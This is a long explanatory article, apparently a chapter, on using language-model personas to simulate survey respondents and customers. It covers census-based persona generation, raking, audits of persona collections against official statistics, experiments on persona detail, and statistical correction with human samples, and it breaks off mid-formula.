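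UserLM-8b did badly on τ-bench. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulated customer matched real people, from 0 to 100, by averaging four measures of behaviour, one of the agent's success rate and one of the ratings given afterwards. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, GPT-4o scored 71.2 and UserLM-8b scored 62.0. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% of people's.

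The agent completed fewer tasks with UserLM-8b and three other specialised models than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this is more likely because these models had trouble following the instructions for their role than because they were realistically difficult customers. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) similarly notes that trained simulators often imitate people better than assistants do, but are harder to adapt to a new kind of user. That matters on τ-bench, where every customer has a different and very specific goal.

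Changing the prompt has had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulated customers to be less polite could bring the agent's success rates closer to its success rates with real people, for some of the groups where the gap had been large. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect the differences they had observed. Some behaviours became more human, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, models with better general performance were not reliably more realistic customers.

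Developers increasingly use simulated users to train assistants as well as to test them. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains a separate assistant with each of several simulated users, then tests the assistants with people. This measures how much training with an unrealistic simulated user harms an assistant's performance with people. For example, an assistant trained only with simulated customers who supply every detail may not learn to ask when one is missing.

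## Building a population of personas and checking it against official statistics

Researchers who want to simulate a population without copying real respondents have to invent the personas. Each persona should be believable, and the collection should contain the right number of each kind of person.

### From a census record or a web page to a persona

The most direct method starts with census data. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a program that samples a "skeleton" of age, gender, education, occupation, region and income, in the combinations found in the real population. A language model then expands each skeleton into a full description. Castricato and colleagues (2025) also used US census data to build PERSONA, a set of 1,586 personas for testing whether AI systems can adapt to users with different values.

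Where only summary tables are available, developers can link them in a probabilistic graphical model, which specifies how each attribute depends on others. It might draw an age first, then an education level typical of that age, then a job. Nvidia's Nemotron-Personas collections use this method. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's software, in which statistical samplers fill some columns of a table and a language model writes others, using the values already drawn. The Korean collection has a million adults, each with a dozen demographic fields and seven written descriptions of subjects such as work, food and family.

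Persona Hub, from the Chinese company Tencent, starts from web text instead. A language model reads a page and describes someone who might have written or read it. Tencent made a billion personas to add variety to AI training data, not to represent a population. Researchers have still used them as survey respondents. *Polypersona* (2025), for example, built its simulated respondents from several thousand of the 200,000 personas in one public release.

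*Synthia* (2025) gives each persona a real person's posts on the social network Bluesky. It removes names and contact details but keeps the record of who interacts with whom, which helps researchers simulate conversations. The personas can represent English-speaking Bluesky users at best.

| Starting point | What it guarantees | What it leaves to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Individual census records | Realistic combinations of the recorded traits, apart from sampling error | Anything the census doesn't ask about, such as hobbies |
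| A probabilistic model of census tables | Only the totals and links that the developers built in correctly | The written descriptions |
| Web pages | A wide range of subjects | Who the person is |
| One user's posts | A real person's words behind each persona | Traits that the posts don't reveal |

Adding personas to a population does not make its proportions more accurate. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person on Earth, each with up to 1,290 attributes. It specifies some dependencies between attributes and rules out incompatible values. But 1,290 attributes form 831,405 pairs, most of which no statistical office has measured. In a test of 400 trials, the simulated users correctly showed or suppressed an assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. This is evidence that they follow their personas, but not that the population has the right proportion of people with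 each behaviour.

### Why correct totals are not enough

Li and colleagues point out that real data sets are too fragmented to build complete profiles of people. One survey might record age and housing, while another records housing and politics.

Suppose a developer knows that 500 of a town's 1,000 adults are young and that 400 rent their homes, but not how many are young renters. Treating age and housing as independent gives 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 200 young renters. The true figure could be 320. The table below shows the effect on a survey about the rush-hour charge if 60% of renters and 30% of owners support it, regardless of age.

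| | Age and housing treated as independent | True population |
|---|---|---|
| Young renters | 200 | 320 |
| Young owners | 300 | 180 |
| Older renters | 200 | 80 |
| Older owners | 300 | 420 |
| Support among all adults | 42% | 42% |
| Support among young adults | 42% | 49% |
| Support among older adults | 42% | 35% |

The invented population matches both official totals and gives the correct overall result, even though it has 120 too few young renters. But it doesn't show the 14-point gap between young and older adults.

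### Recovering the links from a small sample

Iterative proportional fitting, which survey researchers call raking, combines official totals with a small sample of real people. The sample shows how attributes occur together, and the method adjusts its proportions to match the totals. W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan published the method in 1940.

Suppose a survey of 100 people in the town reached too many young people and too many renters. The developer multiplies the young rows by one number and the older rows by another so that each age group has 500 people. That changes the housing totals, so the developer rescales the renters to 400 and the owners to 600. This changes the age totals slightly, so the developer repeats the two steps until both sets of totals are right.

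| Step | Young renters | Young owners | Older renters | Older owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of 100 people | 42 | 18 | 8 | 32 |
| Match the age totals | 350 | 150 | 100 | 400 |
| Match the housing totals | 311 | 164 | 89 | 436 |
| Match the age totals again | 328 | 172 | 85 | 415 |
| Match the housing totals again | 318 | 176 | 82 | 424 |
| Final result | 320 | 180 | 80 | 420 |

The method works here because rescaling leaves one quantity unchanged, the odds ratio:

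(young renters × older owners) / (young owners × older renters).

It is about 9.3 in the survey and in every later row. If age and housing were unrelated, it would be 1.

The accuracy of the result therefore depends on how well the sample captures the link between age and renting. If the survey had happened to find 12 older renters and 28 older owners, instead of 8 and 32, the final number of young renters would be 295. If it had found no older renters, the number of older renters would stay at zero however often the developer rescaled it, and all 400 renters would be young.

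As personas gain detail, more combinations of attributes match no one in the sample. Ten attributes with five possible values each produce nearly 10 million combinations, so a sample of a few thousand people leaves almost all of them empty. The developer then has to merge categories or assume that some attributes are unrelated.

Raking also can't repair a finished set of personas in which the relationships between traits are wrong. The town's 200 young renters, 300 young owners, 200 older renters and 300 older owners already match the official totals for age and home ownership, so raking would change nothing.

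### Jobs, degrees and military service in Korea

Nvidia's Korean collection has this problem with some attributes. *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (Bae, 2026) compared the collection's million personas with Korean statistics. The shares of men and women were almost exactly right, and the provinces' shares were off by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Combinations involving jobs and military service were much less accurate.

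| | Korean reference | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Women among machine operators | 9.7% | 29.3% |
| Women among managers | 18.8% | 39.5% |
| Women among clerical workers | 52.8% | 40.9% |
| Education graduates in professional jobs | 83.0% | 40.2% |
| Young men on active military service | 26–29% (ages 19–22) | 1.1% (ages 19–25) |

The military figure is the hardest to justify. Most young Korean men have to serve, yet the personas most likely to be on active duty were men aged 31 to 35. The comparison for graduates is less exact because the reference is a 2018 survey of recent graduates, but limiting the personas to recent graduates did not narrow the gap.

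Nvidia discloses that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's job separately, with no effects from combinations of them. That might explain some of the errors, but a model with separate influences could still get the effect of sex on jobs right. Bae could not determine whether the errors came from Nvidia's statistical model, its software settings or the language model.

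The strength of the finding also depends on how one classifies the personas' 2,120 job titles. With an automatic classification, the link between sex and occupation was 58% as strong as in the official data, below Bae's threshold of 70%. With a partly hand-checked classification, it was 71% to 73% as strong, just above the threshold. Both classifications showed too many women among managers and machine operators.

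Other parts of the collection passed the checks. First names suited the personas' birth years, and marital status by sex was within three percentage points of official figures. The collection could therefore be safe for studying one subject but badly misleading for another.

Nvidia's American collection had the same problem. About half of its construction labourers were women, compared with about 4% in census data. The French collection had no comparable errors, but it used only eight broad occupational categories, which can hide mistakes.

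Bae also tried to check Persona Hub, but only 1,591 of a million descriptions clearly indicated both sex and one of four occupations. Among those, women made up too large a share of software developers and too small a share of teachers. These descriptions are too little evidence to judge the whole collection, and their small number shows how hard it is to audit personas that consist only of free text.

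### Which population is the right one?

An audit's result can also depend on which official figures the auditor chooses. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) divided the same million Korean personas into 204 groups by sex, age and province. It then measured their total variation distance from official statistics, here the share of personas that would have to change groups to match those statistics.

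| Official reference | Share of personas that would have to change groups |
|---|---|
| Resident register, April 2026 | 1.81% |
| Resident register, January 2025 | 0.75% |
| 2024 census, all residents | 1.42% |
| 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.56% |

The register includes Koreans who live abroad and excludes foreigners. The census counts people who live in Korea, and its figures are available with or without foreign residents. The right population depends on the purpose. An election pollster needs the electorate, while a supermarket would want to include foreign customers.

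The distance is also the most that the share of any subgroup defined by these traits can be off, in percentage points. Song and Hong translate it into a familiar unit by asking how large a random poll would have to be for its margin of error to equal the distance *d*:

n ≈ (0.98 / d)².

A figure of 1.81 points corresponds to a poll of about 2,900 people, and 0.56 points to one of about 30,000. The same collection of personas could therefore look adequate or excellent depending on the reference it is compared with.

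If sex, age and province were unrelated, the distance from the April 2026 register would be 5.2 points. Drawing a million people at random from perfectly accurate proportions would still produce an average distance of 0.51 points, so the distance of 0.56 points from the census of Korean nationals is close to what chance alone would produce. This doesn't establish that Nvidia used that census, because Nvidia's documentation doesn't identify the exact tables, dates or population definitions.

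The register date also affected where the errors appeared. The collection's share of people aged 70 and over was 1.1 percentage points too low compared with the April 2026 register, mostly because of Seoul and the surrounding province, but almost correct compared with the January 2025 register. The main cause was that Korea's population had aged between the two dates, though an auditor who checked only the later one might have blamed the model for generating too few old people.

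Song and Hong then weighted the personas, so that some counted slightly more than others. Raking to the April 2026 totals reduced the distance from 1.81 points to 0.73. Weighting each of the 204 groups directly reduced it to zero, which was possible because even the smallest group had 246 personas. When they used single years of age, 25 of the 2,754 groups were empty, so direct weighting no longer worked for every group.

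Song and Hong's favourable result is compatible with Bae's criticism because the two audits tested different combinations of traits. Nvidia did not disclose any assumption that sex, age and province are independent of one another. Weighting the personas to match the population on those three traits would not turn young male personas into soldiers, or ensure that the model answers as people in each group would.

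### The skews in PersonaFactory

Developers sometimes deliberately leave out real correlations between traits, such as region and occupation. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) used three open language models to write 743,010 profiles, based on lists of 177 countries and 575 occupations. At first, the models relied on stereotypes and made too many Swiss personas watchmakers or software engineers, so the researchers chose each persona's occupation independently of their region.

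That choice makes sense for their purpose, which was to vary how users write in AI training conversations. It would be a mistake in a silicon sample, because countries differ in their shares of farmers and factory workers. Without a link between country and job, farming would be equally common everywhere. Setting the strength of that link requires data on the real proportions, because too strong a link produces stereotypes.

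Doan and colleagues say that their personas are younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than a representative population, and include too many students and technology workers. Only 7.9% have low digital skills. The number of personas per country is also not proportional to population. Indonesia has 27,004 and India 25,947, although India has about five times as many people.

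A separate language model checked the profiles for coherence, plausibility and stereotypes, and about 95% passed. The skews remained because the model scored each profile individually, so a profile of a 24-year-old programmer could pass no matter how many similar ones the collection already had.

### What researchers usually check

Such disclosures are useful partly because persona studies often lack basic evaluation. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 81 articles and found that 45% had no clear evaluation. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 86% of the articles, and about two thirds used only one language model. In some cases, the same model wrote and judged the personas, so its misconceptions could go undetected.

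These articles use personas to represent groups of users for design, in fields from marketing to health care. A designer may reasonably want a memorable character more than exact proportions, but the lack of checks becomes a serious problem when someone uses the same methods to build a silicon sample.

Only nine of the articles compared personas with real-world data or another established standard. In one of them, Gupta and Ranjan compared generated technology workers with LinkedIn records. About 72% of the personas had attended elite universities, compared with 9% of the real workers. Each of these graduates would have seemed plausible on their own, so the error was visible only when they were counted.

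Prompts often give researchers little control over such proportions. *Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025) analysed 83 prompts from 27 articles and found that those specifying a number of personas usually asked for one. If a researcher requests one persona 1,000 times, the model writes each without information about the others, so 400 could be software engineers unless the researcher keeps count or assigns occupations in advance.

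About three quarters of the articles inserted data or other variables into their prompts, which can provide that control. But fewer than a third reported model settings such as temperature, and only six used more than one model, so other researchers would struggle to tell whether a skew came from the prompt, the settings or the model. The two reviews share several authors and draw on overlapping literature, so they are not independent evidence about the field.

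### Can people tell which personas are generated?

Some researchers instead test whether people can tell generated personas from human-written ones. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) asked ten specialists in human–computer interaction to write one persona each and had GPT-4o write ten more. They showed all 20 personas to 54 people without saying which were which. The participants could largely tell them apart. They rated the generated personas as more informative and consistent, but noticed that they tended to follow stereotypes.

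GPT-4o's personas were all aged 27 to 50 and had office jobs, such as data analyst or sales manager. The specialists' personas were aged 10 to 72 and included a firefighter, a gardener, an artist and several retirees. Participants may therefore have recognised the generated personas partly by their occupations. The prompt asked for all ten "user personas" at once without naming a population, so a more specific prompt might have produced a wider range.

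However, an earlier study by Schuller and colleagues, cited by Lazik and colleagues, found no significant difference in perceived quality between generated and human-written personas. The result probably depends on the model, the prompt and the human writers used for comparison.

Passing this test would still be little evidence that a collection of personas represents a population. The human-written personas in the test were not representative either. Seven of the ten were men, their average age was 51, and nobody had based them on data about a particular group of users. A generated set that was indistinguishable from them could have the same faults.

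Judges who read one persona at a time also can't see how often each kind of person occurs. Both versions of the invented town contain young renters, young owners, older renters and older owners, all believable. One version has 120 too few young renters, but someone can find that out only by counting them and comparing the count with real data.

Selecting the most believable personas could make a collection less accurate, because real populations include a few 75-year-old students and software engineers who dislike computers. A judge might reject such personas as inconsistent. PersonaFactory's automatic repairs raised digital skills that seemed implausibly low for people in technical jobs. Such repairs can remove mistakes but also unusual people who really exist.

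## Experiments that change what the persona says

Comparing personas with official statistics can show that they include too many software engineers or too few soldiers, but not how much such errors change a survey's results. To measure that, researchers change only the persona and keep the questions and the answering model the same. Any change in the results beyond chance must then come from the persona.

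Suppose 1,000 personas that list only age, job and city produce 45% support for the rush-hour charge. A language model then adds a paragraph about each person's hobbies and hopes, and support rises to 60%. The paragraphs caused the 15-point rise, but only a human survey could show which figure is closer to the truth. The experiment also can't show what about the paragraphs mattered, because the prompt's length, tone and content all changed at once.

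### Four levels of model-written detail

Li and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that researchers had neglected how personas are written. They ran this experiment with about a million personas and six models that anyone can download. They started from census details and had a language model write more of the persona at each level.

| Level | What the persona contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | Demographic details sampled from census data |
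| 2 | Factual attributes that the model adds, such as income |
| 3 | Subjective attributes as well, such as political views and personality |
| 4 | A free-form description in the model's own words |

The simulated respondents voted in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections and answered 500 opinion questions. As the models wrote more of the persona, the results moved further left and further from reality. In one model's simulation of 2024, the Democrats eventually won every state. Donald Trump actually won 31 of the 50 states. He won Wyoming by about 46 points, so the simulated margin there must have been off by at least that much.

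Li and colleagues also had one model answer as personas that another had written, in case a model answers oddly only when it wrote the persona itself. The invented figures below, on support for the rush-hour charge, show how to read such a comparison.

| | Model X answers | Model Y answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model X writes the personas | 60% | 55% |
| Model Y writes the personas | 50% | 45% |

Changing the writer moves the result by 10 points whichever model answers, and changing the answerer moves it by 5.

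The profiles also became more positive in tone as the models wrote more. That could affect votes, because a persona whose profile never mentions debt or a lost job has less reason to vote against the party in power. But tone and content changed together, so the experiment doesn't show that the tone caused the shift. Rewriting the same facts in a neutral tone would be a more direct test. One exception to the general pattern leaned right, so a pollster can't correct for model-written detail by always moving the result to the right.

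Li and colleagues had no human answers to the questions about personal preferences, so for those questions the experiment shows that the persona's text affects the answers, but not that longer personas were less accurate. The elections and opinion surveys have human benchmarks, but only for the United States. The six models are also now old.

A later test with a commercial model found the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), from Seoul National University and Amazon, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet one fact about a group, such as its age range. They either asked for the group's answers directly or had Claude first write 30 personas from that fact. Writing personas made the answers less accurate on four of five surveys. On one of them, the share of answers that would have to change to match the human results rose from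 13.0% to 15.7%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the field needs a science of persona generation to replace improvised prompts. They call for better methods, human data to test those methods against, and institutions to support the work. They also released their personas for others to study. The most immediate question for anyone writing a persona is which information to include.

### Demographics and interviews

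A persona with only demographic details can make a simulation worse than using no persona at all. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, researchers at Prolific, which supplies human participants for studies, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer choices and had an AI moderator interview them. They then tried to reproduce the answers with increasingly detailed personas.

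Simulating all 996 people from their demographics produced about three times as much error as asking the model once how the public would answer. The personas tended to give the stereotyped, most common answer for their group. Adding the interview transcripts halved this loss of variety, but asking the model once was still more accurate.

Changing how the model answered helped more than changing the persona. When the researchers asked for a probability for each option instead of one answer per persona, the error fell by 35% to 48%. Reweighting the results to match the population couldn't remove the remaining error, and no method was as accurate as a second human sample.

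One of the worst methods for reproducing the distribution was among the best at identifying the most popular option. This is the expected result when a model gives everyone the most common answer. If 60% of people support the charge and every persona does, the simulation identifies the majority view correctly but overstates support by 40 points. A seller who reported only how often its simulations picked the most popular option could make its least accurate method look best.

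Personas built from demographics also failed when compared with ten American and Canadian surveys. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) found that three leading models described groups less accurately than simply assuming every group gave the survey's average answer. Errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. On some questions about access to services, the models erased real differences between groups, while on others they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. A health service that used such personas to find out who struggles to see a doctor could miss the patients who most need help.

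*Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, a smaller study, gave models interviews with staff of after-school programmes and had the models complete a questionnaire about motivation to exercise. Here too, the interviews improved the match with the staff's own answers more than demographic details did, but the simulated answers still varied too little.

### Past answers about the same subject

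Earlier survey answers can help a lot if they concern the same part of a person's life as the question being predicted. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the insurer AXA and two universities used a European survey of people over 50. They gave the open model Qwen3-14B either seven demographic details about each person alone, or those details plus about 175 of the person's answers on health, work, money and family. The model then predicted a withheld answer. The table gives the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the human distribution.

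| Question | Demographics | With past answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you need help reading medical instructions? | 63.8% | 14.5% |
| How is your health? | 51.4% | 13.2% |
| What will €2,000 grow to in two years at 10% interest? | 58.1% | 37.4% |
| How much financial risk would you take? | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Have you been sad or depressed in the last month? | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Average of 15 questions | 42.2% | 28.0% |

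On the interest question, nearly every persona given only demographics gave the correct answer, €2,420. Adding past answers led personas to make some human mistakes, such as forgetting that the first year's interest also earns interest in the second year, but still fewer than people make. A bank that tested a savings leaflet on either set of personas would overestimate how well its customers understood it.

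Part of the gain probably came from near-duplicate questions. Garzón and colleagues withheld only the question they were testing, so a model predicting someone's general health could still see answers about that person's illnesses and energy. They also compared the model with a random forest trained on other people's answers to each question. The forest predicted individuals' answers better on 11 of the 15 questions.

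Past answers were less successful at reproducing a scientific finding. An earlier study of 270 Americans found that the link between financial knowledge and retirement saving depended on a combination of how far ahead people planned and how much risk they accepted. Garzón and colleagues repeated the analysis with personas from an American survey. Personas with past answers showed a significant three-way interaction, as the real participants had, but personas with only demographics did not.

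But the other interactions were wrong. Among people, planning ahead and accepting risk reinforced each other's link with saving, with a coefficient of 0.13. Among the personas with past answers, the coefficient was −0.09, significant in the opposite direction. These personas also showed a significant interaction between knowledge and planning that did not exist among people. A researcher who checked only whether the three-way effect was significant would have counted this as a successful replication.

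### Shopping histories, film reviews and other surveys

Many companies hold purchase records, but most don't have 175 survey answers from each customer. Lee and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn purchase records into personas and guess each person's age, sex, party and other traits. For each demographic group, they chose the 30 personas that Claude was most confident belonged to it, asked each persona to give a probability for every answer, and averaged the probabilities. The figures below are for the General Social Survey.

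| Information in the prompt | Share of answers that would have to change |
|---|---|
| One fact about the group, such as its age range | 15.1% |
| Only that the person is American | 16.0% |
| Personas that Claude wrote from one fact | 16.0% |
| Personas from Amazon shopping histories | 16.3% |
| Personas from answers to a different survey | 16.7% |
| Nothing | 16.9% |
| Personas from film reviews | 16.9% |

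These figures are all close, and Lee and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so the exact order could change. But a persona based on five years of someone's purchases evidently predicted that age group's opinions no better than the words "aged 30–49" did.

Some of the records described a person accurately but put them in the wrong demographic group. If Claude mistakes a woman's film reviews for a man's, her persona's answers are counted as a man's. When Lee and colleagues used the survey respondents' real demographics to put personas in the correct groups, the figure for the different survey fell from 16.7% to 15.4%. Accuracy improved in every comparison of this kind. Showing Claude the real demographics while it wrote the personas had mixed results, and some of those personas focused on surface details such as age instead of the person's interests and habits.

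Claude predicted survey answers more accurately from personas built from the same survey than from one demographic fact. Each persona contained a respondent's real demographics and 80% of their answers. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points in three separate tests, and the improvement was largest for small groups, which are the hardest to survey. However, this method still requires most of the work of a survey, because a company must first ask 80% of the questions.

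The relevance of the information in a persona seems to matter more than the amount. Peng and colleagues found that records of over 500 answers helped digital twins little on topics far from those the records covered.

### Why real detail helps and invented detail can harm

Li and colleagues found that extra detail harmed their simulations, while Garzón and colleagues found that it helped. The two results are compatible because the detail came from different places. A respondent's earlier answer contains information about that respondent. A detail that a model invents from someone's age, sex and city contains no information about the real person beyond those three facts. If D stands for the demographic details, X for the invented ones and Y for the real person's answer, then

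P(Y | D, X) = P(Y | D).

Knowing X doesn't improve the best possible prediction of Y. Invented details can still make the model's answers better or worse, and they cause an error if the model invents them in the wrong proportions.

Suppose 20% of the city's bus drivers cycle on their days off, and those drivers favour the rush-hour charge more than the rest do. If a language model writes 60% of the driver personas as cyclists, the simulation will overstate support for the charge, as it did earlier when too many of the personas were renters. Adding a second invented hobby could make the error larger or smaller, and the model cannot determine which.

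Repeating the simulation would not reveal such an error. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues compared three ways of generating respondents for a survey on plant-based meat: all at once, one after another, and by first writing a varied set of personas and then expanding it. They produced 21 simulated data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and surveyed people in three successive weeks. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research network's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), reports that the simulated samples could become very consistent with their own earlier results without matching people equally well.

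Invented details are safer if something other than the model determines how common they are. Two methods from 2026 try to do this, one using published research and the other using fixed probabilities.

### Choosing attributes from published studies

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPersona*, start from the problem that researchers usually choose a persona's attributes by habit. Age and income might say little about who believes false headlines, for example, while a person's tendency to stop and think might say more. The researchers built a database of 11,638 studies of people from leading social science journals. GPT-5.2 read each title and abstract and recorded which traits the study had linked. Given a new question, such as whether people support a rush-hour charge, the method has five steps:

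1. Search the database for relevant studies, have a language model rank the best 100, and keep 20.
2. Combine their findings into a diagram in which demographic details influence psychological traits, and those traits influence the answer.
3. Give each trait a score equal to the number of findings that link it to demographics plus the number that link it to the answer. Keep the three traits with the highest scores.
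4. Draw each persona's demographics from individual census records.
5. Draw the three traits from a Gaussian copula, so that they vary with the demographics and with one another.

Suppose four findings link demographics to concern about the environment, and six link that concern to support for road charges. Concern about the environment then scores 10. A trait with one finding of each kind scores 2, even if its effect on support is much stronger. The method therefore favours traits that researchers study often, which are not always the ones that predict best.

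The numbers are also only partly empirical. Most abstracts give the direction of a link but not its strength, so GPT-5.2 supplied many of the strengths itself, along with the rough shape of each trait's distribution. People checked a sample of these against the full papers.

Ye and colleagues tested MetaPersona on people's ability to tell real headlines from fake ones, support for reducing income differences, and software developers' views of AI tools. They compared it with personas that had only demographics, personas with an invented life story, and personas whose psychological traits a language model had chosen. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the best of these three alternatives first, then the result for MetaPersona.

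| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines: average individual error, from 0 to 1 | 0.257 → 0.216 | 0.192 → 0.171 | 0.217 → 0.192 |
| Income differences: average individual error, in points on a five-point scale | 0.812 → 0.832 | 0.881 → 0.863 | 0.988 → 0.972 |
| Income differences: Wasserstein distance from the human distribution | 0.570 → 0.642 | 0.360 → 0.524 | 0.371 → 0.364 |
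| AI tools: agreement beyond chance (higher is better) | 0.073 → 0.320 | 0.066 → 0.308 | 0.089 → 0.402 |

The results are good for headlines and AI tools but mixed for income differences, where the method made the distribution clearly worse with two of the three models. Ye and colleagues suggest the method helps most when the answer depends on traits that demographics don't capture.

That explanation works better for whole populations than for individuals. The method draws each persona's traits from the person's demographics, so it can't capture a particular developer's unusual scepticism. Its better individual predictions must come from making better use of the demographics or from correcting answers that were too high or too low for everyone. On headlines, this correction accounts for at least some of the gain, because GPT-5.2's average overestimate fell from 0.248 to 0.118. Ye and colleagues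 did not compare the method with the average human answer, which would have shown how much of the gain remained after that correction.

Creating a set of personas costs less than $0.50 because a statistical program samples them, instead of a language model writing each one. The company still has to pay for the model's answers, which usually cost more than the personas.

### Giving personas hidden differences

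Bang and colleagues make personas of the same party differ by giving them hidden traits, which a program draws at random and then keeps fixed. Their method, called latent-predisposition personas, has four steps.

For each persona, the researchers draw a level of interest in politics, a rating for the importance of each of six values (such as tradition and security), and a position relative to its own party on each subject (such as taxes). The probabilities below follow from the researchers' settings and show how often personas at each level of interest depart from their party.

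| Interest in politics | Share of personas | Same view as the party | Somewhat different | Noticeably different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 35% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Low | 40% | 19% | 34% | 47% |

**Asking the question.** The prompt describes these traits in plain sentences, and the researchers read the model's probability for each answer.

**Sharpening** raises every probability to the power 1/0.15, or about 6.7, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A persona that was 60% likely to support a policy becomes 94% likely to support it. The chance that two separate answers from that persona agree rises from 52% to 88%.

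**Calibration** shifts the simulated answers to match human results. If 60% of simulated respondents support a policy and 45% of people do, the researchers cut each persona's probability of supporting it by a quarter and add the difference to its probability of opposing it. The most supportive personas remain the most supportive. In the main version, the researchers do this separately for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

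The hidden traits account for most of the improvement. On one survey with Qwen3.8-27B, the error in the correlations between answers was 1.65, versus 2.15 for the best equally consistent alternative. Two human samples differed by 1.10, so the method closed about half of the gap between that alternative and the human samples. In a separate check, replacing the hidden traits with hobbies and daily routines gave an error of 2.10, so the benefit did not come from the longer prompt.

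The language model's contribution varied by model. Bang and colleagues numerically adjusted the answers of ordinary demographic personas to reflect the hidden traits, without showing the model those traits. This achieved most of the improvement with Qwen but almost none with Gemma 4, so Gemma 4 had to read the traits to produce coherent answers.

The method also reduced false changes of opinion. Over ten days, 8.1% of people's answers moved from one side of a question to the other. For Qwen's personas, the figure was 7.4% with the hidden traits and 15% to 18% with the usual alternatives. Gemma's personas changed sides too rarely, only 0.4% of the time, because the researchers had chosen the amount of sharpening for Qwen.

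For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which personas did better depended on the calibration. When Bang and colleagues matched only the overall human results, the correlation error was 2.47 with the hidden traits and 3.91 with the rival personas. When they matched the results for each party, the rival personas had the lower error, 1.91 against 2.22. They left out sharpening because they could not read this model's probabilities.

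Hidden traits did not make the personas react realistically to messages. In an experiment on support for government spending, a relevant news story moved people's answers by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. It moved ordinary Qwen personas by 0.64 and those with hidden traits by 0.39 to 0.48, which is still about four to five times the effect on people.

A company must also name in the persona each subject it plans to ask about, because a persona that disagrees with its party on taxes does not reliably disagree with it on subjects the prompt leaves out. Calibration requires human answers to the same question, which a company would not have for a new question.

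## Combining simulated answers with a human sample

A company with a new question can usually afford to ask at least some people. It can then use their answers to correct the simulation's error on that question. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration and contrast it with the more common approach of trusting a model on a new question because it matched people in earlier studies.

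### Why past matches don't guarantee the next one

A model may have matched the earlier studies because they were in its training text. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely check for this. The commercial models that imitate people best are also the hardest to check, because their developers don't publish the training data.

Small errors can also distort a result if they vary with what the researcher is studying. Suppose a model overstates support for the rush-hour charge by 3 points among renters and understates it by 3 points among owners. Its average error is zero if the two groups are the same size, but the simulated gap between them is 36 points instead of 30. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet a regression that used them was off by about 30%. The regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the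 true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher can't rule out such errors in advance without the human answers that the simulation was supposed to replace.

Past matches between simulated and human answers are better evidence if the researcher picks the test questions at random from a fixed list. If a company has 200 versions of a product description and surveys people about a random 40, the model's average accuracy on those 40 is a fair estimate of its accuracy on all 200, even if it has memorised some of them. But that estimate doesn't extend to a description that isn't on the list.

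### Subtracting the model's average error

The best-known correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Applied to the rush-hour charge, it has four steps:

1. Interview a random sample of 1,000 residents. Suppose 43% support the charge.
2. Write a persona for each of these residents and simulate their answers. Suppose 58% of the simulated answers support the charge, so the model is 15 points too high.
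3. Simulate 50,000 other residents from the same population. Suppose 60% support the charge.
4. Subtract the error from the large simulation: 60 − 15 = 45%.

Adding the difference between the two simulated figures to the interview figure gives the same result: 43 + (60 − 58) = 45%. The interviews happened to reach slightly too few of the people who the model predicts would support the charge, and the correction makes up for that. The model's bias affects both simulated figures, so it cancels out on average, however large it is.

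Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already had this calculation. Statisticians call it the difference estimator and use it when they have some information about people they did not interview.

The correction is right on average only if the interviewed people are a random sample of the target population, or if weighting can make them equivalent to one. Suppose the interviews come from an online panel whose members like the charge more than similar residents who aren't on the panel. The model's measured error will then be too small, and the corrected figure will still be too high, even if more people are simulated. The personas must also describe people from the same population as the interviewees, and the model's training data must not include the interviews.

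Each correction applies to a single figure. A council that wants to know the gap between renters and owners has to repeat the calculation for each group, using only that group's interviews.

### How much the simulation adds

If the model predicts individuals poorly, adding the full difference between the two simulations can make the estimate worse. Researchers therefore multiply it by a weight, λ:

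corrected estimate = H + λ(S − S₀).

Here H is the average human answer, S₀ is the average simulated answer for the people interviewed, and S is the average simulated answer in the large simulation. With a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human answers, and with a weight of 1, it is the same as the calculation above.

The best weight depends on the correlation r between simulated and real answers. Let σ² be the variance of people's answers, s the spread of the simulated answers as a share of the human spread, and n the number of interviews. With unlimited simulated answers, S has no chance error, and the variance of the corrected estimate is

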